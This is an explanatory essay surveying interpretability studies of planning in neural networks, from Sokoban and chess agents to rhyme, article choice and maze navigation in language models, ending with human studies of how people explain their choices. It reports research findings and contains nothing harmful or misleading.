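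Sokoban is also unusually easy to plan in. The whole board is visible, nothing happens by chance, each push has a local effect, and the boxes and targets are obvious places to start a route. Bush and colleagues report preliminary evidence of planning in a simplified Pac-Man, another game on a grid. They acknowledge that it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

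Other networks show signs of something similar, including look-ahead in a chess network. *HRM-Agent* (2025) describes a recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning to navigate changing mazes. Its internal state settled faster when it could carry over the state from the previous move, and changed more before settling when the maze had changed. A stored path to the goal would explain this, but so could other kinds of stored information.

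*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), a study of small language models, describes the Sokoban networks as "trained for planning". Their reward depended on solving levels, not on having a plan, but short-sighted moves do so much harm in Sokoban that planning helps a network greatly. The Sokoban results show that model-free training can produce a representation of the means to an end that the network uses, but they give little evidence of how often this happens in tasks where planning is less useful.

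### How much evaluation planning requires

In reinforcement learning, planning usually means consulting an explicit world model, which a model-free network lacks by definition. Bush and colleagues therefore counted a system as planning if it somehow predicts and evaluates the consequences of its actions, with or without a separate model. They point out that classical AI treats planning as a search for actions that reach a goal, and that neuroscientists define it as choosing actions by the desirability of their outcomes. Neither definition requires a separate component. The change seems reasonable, because a prediction can guide a choice wherever in the network it occurs. But the case that the network plans then depends heavily on whether it really evaluates its plans.

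The evidence on whether the network searches is mixed. The 2024 study distinguished having a plan from searching, which it defined as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. It concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search, partly because the researchers could not find a value attached to each plan. The 2025 study found competing routes side by side, with strengths that work somewhat like values. Targets strengthen a route, walls weaken it, and the network chooses the strongest one.

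These strengths do not measure expected reward. Every step carried a penalty in training, so a shorter route was worth more. To test whether the network preferred shorter routes for this reason, the researchers gave it two partly built routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each with two squares left to complete. It chose the longer one. When they left three squares to complete on the longer route and two on the shorter, it chose the shorter. The network seems to favour whichever route connects first, or the one that connects more strongly if both connect at the same time. The first to connect is normally the shortest, because routes grow by a limited number of squares at a time.

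The network therefore evaluates whether a series of pushes will get a box to a target, but hardly compares how good the successful routes are. This evaluation is limited, but it does concern the link between means and end. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that pursues a goal by internal optimisation. They note that its goal differs slightly from the training reward because it omits the penalty for each step. Whether the label fits depends on whether competition between routes counts as optimisation.

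Their account of the mechanism is also incomplete, because it doesn't explain what makes the network leave one box half-way and work on another, or why moving the player by a single square sometimes changes the chosen plan. The parts they have explained are good evidence that the network meets the belief criterion psychologists apply to rats, because it stores what a push does and uses this information to choose its moves. The evidence on the desire criterion is weaker, since these experiments changed walls and routes but not what a target was worth. The network can't report any of this, because it outputs only a move and an estimate of future reward.

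## Look-ahead in a chess network, and when it is overruled

The Sokoban network usually acts on the strongest route it has formed. A much larger network that plays chess also represents its own future moves, but it sometimes plays a different move from the one those representations support.

### Leela without its search program

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess program modelled on Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. Leela combines a neural network with a search program that tries out sequences of moves and works out the position each one leads to. The network's policy head gives every legal move a probability, which the search uses to choose where to look first. Its value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Leela then plays the move the search has visited most often.

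Programmers wrote the search to look ahead, so researchers who want to know whether the network has learned to do this itself leave the search out, give the network a position and read off its most probable move. Even without search, a Leela policy network reached a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess, which is far better than most amateurs but below the best humans.

In training, the policy head learned to match the share of a search's visits that went to each move. It could do this by looking ahead itself, or by recognising patterns that tend to go with good moves, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once.

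The most-studied version has 15 layers and roughly 100 million weights. It is a transformer, like most language models, but it keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares instead of each word. *Chessformer* (2026), which describes this type of chess network, notes that researchers can therefore attribute activations directly to squares. Components called attention heads pass information between the squares. For each board position, a head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, which set how much information each square receives from every other.

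### Evidence of look-ahead

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) searched for representations of later moves. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The checkmate is the third move, counting each player's turn as one. If the network chooses the knight move because of the checkmate, the activations on h4 should affect that choice.

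To test this, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as removing a pawn, so that the first move was no longer good. They then patched the network's activations for one square from the altered board into a run on the original board. They used only changes that hardly affected a much weaker chess network, because a simple rule of thumb would probably miss those changes too.

They measured the effect in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct move. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's target, lowered them by only 0.55 on average, equivalent to a fall from 50 to 37 per cent. The altered square mattered most in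 early layers, the third move's target in middle layers and the first move's target in late layers. Information about the third move thus seems to travel back to the first move's target square.

One attention head in layer 12 appears to carry some of this information. Jenner and colleagues deleted the attention weight through which the first move's target receives information from the third move's target. In more than 10 per cent of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Deleting the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. It is remarkable that one of the network's roughly 1.5 million such weights matters this much, although deleting it had less effect in most puzzles.

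Other heads link each square to those a particular piece, such as a knight, could reach from it. In the heads for the piece making the third move, the researchers cut every link from that move's target square except the one to the piece's starting square, which they kept so that the network could still represent the move itself. Among puzzles with more than three moves, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of cases, while cutting the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network seems to use these heads to work out what a piece could do from its future square.

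The researchers also trained a simple probe to predict where the third move would land. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights. This shows that the network encodes the third move, and the patching and deletion experiments show that it uses this information to choose the first move.

### Longer lines and alternatives

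*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this work to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Probes were less accurate for more distant moves. For the seventh, their accuracy was low but above that of probes on a random network. In most types of five-move puzzle, patching the fifth move's target affected the choice of the first move.

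These effects varied greatly in size with the type of position. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and it mattered more if the line ended in checkmate. Another head was more active in positions without checkmate. But the layer-12 head seemed to respond to the same pattern of captures whether the pattern began at the first move or the third, which suggests the mechanism works at more than one distance into the future.

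Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play per puzzle. Cruz studied 609 positions in which the network gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the third move's target square in one line often made the other line's first move more likely. This suggests that the network represents both futures. It is weaker evidence that the network compares them, because the probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering one move's probability tends to raise the other's. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot settle whether the network plans or does sophisticated pattern matching.

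### How the researchers chose the puzzles

These experiments used positions in which look-ahead was especially likely. Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning move. They discarded puzzles that the weaker network could solve, puzzles that Leela failed, and puzzles without a fairly obvious reply from the opponent. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 per cent. In 83 per cent of these, the first two moves landed on the same square, usually because the opponent captured a sacrificed piece. The figure for the original collection was 47 per cent.

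The researchers chose puzzles by their difficulty and by the moves the networks preferred, without looking at activations, so the selection does not make the argument circular. But because of the selection, we can infer little from the results about how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play. Even among the selected puzzles, the effects were weaker when the first two moves landed on different squares. In those puzzles, the single weight in layer 12 mattered less than the head's other weights combined.

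The researchers kept only puzzles that Leela solved, so they also excluded any case in which look-ahead works but the network still plays the wrong move.

### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked for such cases by reading a choice of move from every layer. For each layer, they switched off everything the later layers would add, kept the steps that rescale the activations, and passed the result to the policy head, which normally receives only the last layer's output. This technique, called the logit lens, shows which move the network would play if its calculation stopped at that layer.

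The moves it gave for the middle layers were sensible chess moves. In a tournament between the layers, Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength, rose from 351 at the input to 993 at layer 5. They then rose slowly to 1,117 at layer 11, before climbing to 1,670 at layer 13, the second-to-last layer, and 2,268 for the complete network.

The researchers also found many "forgotten puzzles", their term for puzzles in which a middle layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these, along with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. They also required the network, once given the correct first move, to assign a probability above 50 per cent to each of its own later moves in the winning line.

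In one forgotten puzzle, capturing on f1 with the queen forces checkmate on the next move. The capture had a probability of 88.3 per cent in layer 12, 30.6 per cent in layer 13 and 5.8 per cent in the final output. The network's first choice was a quiet queen move to c8, after which its position is lost.

A middle layer might give the right move a high probability without any look-ahead. In this puzzle, the queen capture was already the most probable move in the first layer, where the network tends to give any capture a high probability. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching again showed that the third move's target square mattered in the middle layers and the first move's target square in the late ones. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on solved puzzles. Deleting the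 single weight in layer 12 lowered the probability of the queen capture in the final output from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent.

So the look-ahead mechanism still works in forgotten puzzles, but the middle layers may not depend on it for every solution. The researchers examined 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and layer 13 still ranked the correct move first. Deleting the weight removed that move from first place in 29.9 per cent of them, compared with 9.8 per cent when they deleted the head's other weights instead. Also deleting the matching weight in a second head raised the 29.9 per cent to 44.4 per cent. These are minimum estimates of how often the middle layers depend on look-ahead, because the information may also travel by other routes. In the remaining cases, the middle layers may have found the move by look-ahead that these deletions did not block, or by simpler means.

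### A learned preference for safe play

In 87.3 per cent of the puzzles with forgotten solutions, the player has to sacrifice material, and most of the correct moves are checks or captures. The network replaced the correct move with a quiet one in 68.3 per cent of cases. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had learned to favour safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions.

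They tested this with measures of king safety and threats from an older version of Stockfish, another chess program. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how much a measure $c$ would change on average if the network picked its move from that layer's probabilities:

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability the layer gives move $m$, and $\Delta c_m$ is the change the move causes. Suppose an attack lowers the safety of the player's king by 20 points and a retreat raises it by 20. A layer that gives the attack a probability of 0.75 and the retreat 0.25 scores −10, and a later layer that reverses these probabilities scores +10. In 10,000 positions from games between chess programs, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

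To counter this preference, the researchers calculated the direction in the activations that most affects how strongly the network favours reducing the opponent's threats, then pushed the activations the opposite way at layer 13. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. Random directions worked much less well. The researchers had chosen the direction and the strength of the push without using these puzzles.

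This is good evidence that the preference contributes to the failures, but steering did more than recover solutions the network had already found. In a separate collection of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had solved. Puzzles often reward checks and sacrifices, so a general push towards aggressive moves would help with many of them. Sandmann and colleagues found that steering worked somewhat better for measures that separate such moves from others, but steering against opponent threats worked better than that relationship predicted.

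Steering at layer 2 recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. In these, about three quarters of the gain in the correct move's log odds appeared only in the final layer. Early steering therefore seems to work mainly by weakening the late change of move, rather than by helping the middle layers find a better solution.

Removing the final layer would not be a good remedy. Layer 13 ranks the correct first move highest in 43.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, but in only 76.7 per cent of those the complete network solves. The final layer also makes the network much stronger overall, adding about 600 Elo points.

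The training objective favours the correct move in the forgotten puzzles. When the researchers ran the training search on them, it gave that move an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits, so the network would have learned to favour it if these positions had come up in training. The complete Leela program solves 99.1 per cent of the forgotten puzzles when it can search 2,048 positions. Forgotten puzzles also occur in other Leela networks, although the researchers did their causal experiments on only one.

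### Representing the winning move without playing it

The network fails a test of competence on every forgotten puzzle. Yet in many of them it represents the winning moves, and this representation still raises the probability of the correct first move, but not enough for the network to play it. A wrong action is therefore weak evidence that a system lacks information about the right one.

The evidence from the value head is more mixed. In 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles, it gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. This does not show that the network knew it could win when it chose its move, because the researchers obtained these estimates by making each move and giving the network the resulting position. The value head's average estimate of the chance of a win was only 21.6 per cent before any move and 75.6 per cent after the correct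 move. In the puzzle with the queen capture, the estimate rose from 1.4 to 99.8 per cent.

The network can therefore favour the winning move in its middle layers while estimating that the position is probably not a win. It has information about the winning move, but this information doesn't reach every part of the network that could use it. If knowing how to win requires combining this information with a correct judgement of where the move leads, the network often doesn't know how to win in these positions.

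### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People can sometimes learn from a policy even if it cannot explain its moves. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) showed that probes could recover many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked instead for concepts that humans might not have, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

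They treated a concept as a direction $v$ in the network's activations. AlphaZero's search supplied a preferred line of play and a worse one from the same position. The researchers then looked for the simplest direction, meaning one with few large components, that satisfied

$$v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^-$$

at every step $t$, where $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations along the better and the worse line. Such a direction stands for something that the better line has more of throughout. For other concepts they reversed the inequality, because a good plan may work by avoiding something.

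This produced many directions, some of which applied to only a single position. To find useful ones, Schut and colleagues trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, then tested it on new positions of the same kind. They eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts this way. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the rest because activations from AlphaZero's games did not describe them consistently better than activations from human games.

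Each grandmaster solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

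Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. Their results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, provoking a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, and then retreated it to e3. Later in the line, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that works only because of the earlier pawn move. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, but concede that their description may be incomplete.

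The study was very small, and every grandmaster saw AlphaZero's solutions, so there was no comparison group. The solutions may have prompted them to look for stranger moves, although Schut and colleagues think players of this strength are less easily prompted this way. The results suggest that experts can learn from examples to find more of AlphaZero's moves, but not that they learned the concept AlphaZero used. The examples also came from AlphaZero's network and search together, so some of what the grandmasters learned may have come from the search.

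## Planning ahead inside language models

The chess network outputs one move at a time but can represent later moves. A language model also outputs one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and is at first trained only to predict the next one. Some researchers doubt for this reason that it can plan. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) discuss the argument that a system which spends the same short time on every token cannot reason in a principled way. They reply that simple, rough planning might still be possible. People are often poor planners too, but they plan a few words ahead when they speak.

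A language model's design allows it to plan ahead. Only the activations at the latest token directly determine the next one, but attention heads let them use information the model computed earlier, such as at the end of the previous line of a poem. Training may encourage planning, because an error in the last word of a line leads to adjustments in all the weights that contributed to it, including those used several words earlier. But training may also produce a model that doesn't work out a rhyme until it has to write one.

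A language model can also write its plan out. Before booking a trip, it might list the flight, the hotel and the train. The list becomes part of the text the model works from, and a person can read it too. Maar and colleagues call such a plan explicit, and call a plan implicit if it exists only in activations. Being able to predict a model's later words from its activations is not enough to show that it has an implicit plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could easily predict its output several steps ahead, although counting in twos takes no planning.

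### A rhyme chosen before the line

Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of planning because the first line sets the rhyme before the model starts writing the second. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing a plausible line and choosing a rhyming word only when it reached the end.

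The researchers approximated the model's calculation with 30 million features, many of which stand for a recognisable concept, and traced the ones that contributed to "rabbit". Some of the most important were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", and these later helped produce the final word.

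The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features, and the model ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead. The word "like" also disappeared, because the "rabbit" features had promoted features for comparisons, which had promoted "like". The planned word had therefore shaped the words leading up to it.

The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into the model for a random sample of 25 poems, and in 70 per cent of cases the model ended its line with the injected word. After a first line ending in "light", for example, it wrote about a meadow's "verdant green". The couplet no longer rhymed, but the line led naturally to its new ending. In the one poem where they tried the injection at different positions, it affected the last word only when made at the line break.

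This is strong evidence that the model sometimes chooses a word in advance and writes towards it, but weaker evidence of how often it does so. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tool missed the planned words in the other poems, or the model didn't always plan.

### An article that depends on the next word

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning in a language model. The first, forward planning, is that an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for the later one. Suppose a model continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". It may represent Austin as soon as it reaches "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin".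 This would only be forward planning, because "is" would be the obvious next word whatever the capital was called.

The main test requires the model to plan only one word ahead. It has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", but the article comes first, and "a" is much more common in English than "an". To write "an", the model needs information about the noun that will follow. In the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, features for accountants are active at the word "is". They activate features that promote the beginning of "accountant", which in turn activate features that promote "an". The model then writes "an accountant".

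Hanna and Ameisen analysed five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. When "a" was correct, all five chose it more than 80 per cent of the time. When "an" was correct, only the largest chose it that often. The two smallest always wrote "a", and the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters fell in between. The smaller models' errors don't seem to come from failing to work out the later word. In a similar test, they could calculate that one dog remained after four of five had left, but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

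To test whether the features mattered, the researchers deleted them in cases a model had got right and raised them to five times their usual strength in cases it had got wrong. Deleting them made a correct "an" less likely, and boosting them made it much more likely, even in the two middle-sized models. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", which a model can get right by default. Boosting random features did not help.

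The features for "accountant" seem to promote "an" mostly through the separate features for "an", rather than directly because the two words so often appear together. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the "accountant" features while holding all the others fixed, the effects were much smaller, and boosting the features hurt as often as it helped. They also argue that the model isn't just treating "an accountant" as a single long word that starts with "an", because the same mechanism appears in "there is 1 dog left", which is unlikely to be treated as a single word.

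### Couplets in the same models

The Qwen-3 models planned much less when they wrote poetry. Given 985 first lines, the 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. The larger models wrote most of the second line with little sign of planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect that a line is about to end made the models attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound to rhyme with.

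Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for that sound at the end of the first line and added features for a different one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme up to about 40 per cent of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the model's original line and the line it had written under this intervention, then had the model complete each one while they steered it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme equally often after either line, whereas it should have done so more often after the altered line if that line had prepared for the rhyme. Without steering, the model returned to the original rhyme after nearly 60 per cent of the altered lines.

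In a few couplets, the largest model had features for a specific word just before it wrote the phrase containing that word, such as "night" before "in the night". When the researchers added such features while a model was continuing a children's story, the model sometimes wrote a suitable phrase, such as "had a recurring dream". Larger models did this more often. Qwen-3 therefore seems to prepare for short phrases more than for whole lines.

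### Where the rhyme is stored

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, including some from the Qwen-3 family. They averaged a model's activations over first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average over first lines with another, and added the difference to the activations at a single token near the end of a first line. Most models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. The earlier words in that line changed too. After a first line ending in "wing", one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards another rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

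To test whether the earlier words in a line prepared for the rhyme, the researchers gave each model only the second line it had written, with the last word removed, and had it supply that word. Every model chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, and lines written under steering led to the intended rhyme about as often as ordinary ones. Steering also changed the choice between "a" and "an" in answers to questions. This result is harder to interpret because every pair of nouns had one that takes "a" and one that takes "an", so the added direction may have promoted the article itself instead of the noun.

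Steering worked in all 23 models at the last word of the first line. But the second line has to rhyme with this word, so changing its activations may be much like changing the prompt. Steering there would affect any model that attends to that word when it produces the rhyme, whether or not it had planned anything. The line break has no sound of its own, so if changing its activations changes the rhyme, the model must have stored information there and used it later.

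In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the two positions by taking pairs of prompts that differed in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear", and copying activations from one prompt into the other. The table gives the percentage of second lines that took on the other prompt's rhyme when Ma and Rui copied the activations from every layer. Llama is a family of open models from Meta, and Gemma is one from Google.

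| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Probes could predict the coming rhyme word from the line break in the largest model of each family, but only the largest Gemma model relied on information there. In that model, five attention heads that carry information from the first line's last word to the line break accounted for most of the effect. The Qwen and Llama models encode the rhyme at the line break but seem to get it from the first line's last word when they write the rhyme. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, but the differences are too large for that to matter much.

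In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to repeat the Claude experiment on four small open models, the largest with 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a word at the line break strongly affected the start of the next line rather than its end. In one test on Gemma-2-2B, the injected word became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end did not change to match it. The choice of features may have contributed, because Jacopin searched for features that directly promote a word, and these may differ from features used to plan it.

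In a further test on the same model, Jacopin used no features and instead replaced all of the model's activations at the line break with those from a poem that differed only in the word the next line had to rhyme with. The other poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could be due to chance. Jacopin concludes that the Claude result does not extend to these small models, but does not claim that it was wrong.

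### Improvising a couplet, planning a program

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2-2B the line about the carrot, and it replied, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as planning only if it represented a later word and if suppressing it removed that word, changed the next word and changed at least one word in between. No feature met this definition. The model improvised the rhyme, since the features that promoted "habit" had an effect only at the last step, when cues about sound and about compulsion ("had to grab") combined to select it.

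The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. After the name of the list it wrote a comma, which left room for an instruction to sort by item 1, Python's label for the second item. When the researchers suppressed features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its tests.

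The researchers examined 60 programming tasks that the model could solve. They classed 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and reached no verdict on the other 36. A version of the model without instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. This untuned version sometimes planned badly. In one task, it represented both a number that belonged in the formula and a minus sign that did not, and it wrote the correct formula once the researchers suppressed the minus sign. Since the untuned version could already plan, instruction tuning seems to have improved the model's choice of plan.

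### Why the studies disagree

Differences between models explain part of the disagreement. Ma and Rui ran the same test on the same task with several models, and the result for Gemma-3-27B differed from all the others. Size alone can't explain this, because a Llama model with more than twice as many parameters did not use the line break. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break strongly affected only two sizes of model, Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B.

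How much a model plans ahead also depends on the task. Gemma-2-2B planned parts of its programs but improvised its couplet. The largest Qwen-3 model that Hanna and Ameisen analysed planned ahead for the word "accountant" but hardly at all for a rhyme.

Qwen-3 models passed Maar and colleagues' test of backward planning in couplets but mostly failed Hanna and Ameisen's. The first test checks whether a line suggests its rhyme more strongly than chance, and a few words just before the end can be enough to pass. The second is harder to pass, as it checks whether a line written under steering leads to the new rhyme better than the original line does. Both results are compatible with a model that prepares for a rhyme only in the last few words. Maar and colleagues' closer study of Gemma-2-9B also suggests late preparation, because the attention heads that carried the rhyme usually influenced the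 choice of words only towards the end of the line.

Claude 3.5 Haiku is still the clearest case of a model that picks a word before starting a line and builds the line around it. Outsiders can't run the other tests on it, because Anthropic has not released its weights.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that early training puts little pressure on a model to plan. The training text supplies the correct next word whatever the model predicted, so a model that wrongly predicts "a" still continues from "an". A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output has to continue from its own mistakes, which may put more pressure on it to plan.

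### From later words to consequences

A model that writes "an" because "accountant" will follow is choosing a means to an end, if we treat its words as actions and the text as its environment. But the model also writes the later word, so nothing outside it has to respond. A rule of grammar links the two words, and the model can follow it without knowing what accountants do. By contrast, when the Sokoban network plans a push, the rules of the game determine where the box goes, and the plan fails if the network has encoded those rules wrongly. Backward planning in text is therefore good evidence that a model uses a representation of its own future output, but much weaker evidence that it represents what that output will bring about.

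The programming tasks are closer to action in the world, because a program works or fails when someone runs it. But Nainani and colleagues showed only that the model prepared for a later piece of code. The model may have learned which pieces go together without predicting what the program would do.

Training a model to write about the future doesn't necessarily close this gap. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) reports that agents trained only on examples in a look-ahead format learned to imitate the structure of foresight but didn't reliably predict what would happen.

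### Longer plans in agents

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, navigate mazes drawn in text. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. It may have learned from text about games that keys are worth having. Fetching the key when the door was locked is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model represented the key as a means of opening the door.

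The researchers also trained a small network to predict the agent's next ten moves from its activations. Before the agent began its written reasoning, the network predicted the next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time and all of the next five moves 7.3 per cent of the time. Random guessing would achieve 25 and 0.1 per cent, but this is a weak comparison because a trained network could learn regularities in sensible routes through a maze. After the reasoning, the network's accuracy rose to 66.5 per cent for the next move but fell for longer sequences.

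It is less clear whether the agent used this information. In preliminary experiments, the researchers patched in activations from a maze where they had moved the agent or the goal. This changed the agent's choice only when they patched every layer at once, either at the tokens that depicted the maze or just before the action. Patching the maze tokens at every layer is close to giving the agent a different maze, so it is little evidence of a plan.

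Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried more targeted changes on the same model. They changed activations at the last 12 tokens of its reasoning, where a probe could read how settled the choice was. Adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6 per cent of cases, no more often than a random direction did. Replacing all the activations there with those from a different decision produced that decision's action in 20.8 per cent of cases at the best layer. Changes to the written reasoning redirected the choice far more often. In three cases, the agent walked into a wall even though it had correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. Three cases can't establish how often this happens, but they show that a model can have correct information about what a move will do and still make the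 wrong move.

In other agents, too, probes can read information from the activations that has little or no effect on the agent's next action when patched. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) examined agents that use software tools in sequence, where one call may need the result of another. A probe could read these dependencies from the activations of Qwen3-32B. Patching the activations changed what a probe read later in the sequence, but did not shift the agent's next call towards the intended one at either of the two layers tested. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports that, in two smaller Qwen agents, patching the directions that encode a fact about the environment had little effect on the action. Patching other parts of the agents' history did affect it, so the fact may influence the action by a route that the probe misses.

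These agents' activations may still contain longer plans, spread over more layers and tokens than the researchers changed. But none of the targeted changes controlled an agent's actions nearly as reliably as replacing the taxi's position did in the Manhattan network.

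## Stated reasons compared with what changed the answer

Okcu and colleagues found that editing an agent's written reasoning changed its next move far more often than altering its activations did. Reasoning text can therefore influence a choice, but it may still misstate why the agent made it. To check a stated reason, researchers need independent evidence of what changed the answer. Psychologists have long checked people's stated reasons this way, by varying one feature of a situation, measuring its effect on what people choose, and then asking them why they chose it.

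### How people explain their choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

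In an older experiment that Nisbett and Wilson discuss, the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. If someone was stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Most people then solved the problem within 45 seconds, by tying a weight to one cord and swinging it towards the other. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. One participant, a psychology professor, said the idea had come with images of monkeys swinging from trees. Some people had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

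In a third experiment, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The pairs made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the target word doubled from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but hardly ever mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

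When the researchers asked directly, about a third of the students said that the pairs had probably influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson checked these reports by dividing the number of people who reported an influence by the estimated number who were influenced. Suppose 20 of 100 students say "Tide" after seeing the cue and 10 of 100 say it without the cue. The cue then accounts for about 10 answers, so if 15 students report its influence, the ratio is 150 per cent. The actual ratios ranged from 0 to 244 per cent, so for some words more people reported an influence than the cue was estimated to have affected.

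Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people do not observe how they reach such decisions. People look for a plausible cause, much as an outsider would, and they are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that an effect measured across a group cannot show what any one person was able to report (cited in Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*). In the detergent example, nobody knows which 10 of the 20 students would have said "Tide" anyway. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that critics of introspection confuse a decision process with its causes. A shopper could correctly report choosing the pair that seemed softest without knowing that its position had made it seem so.

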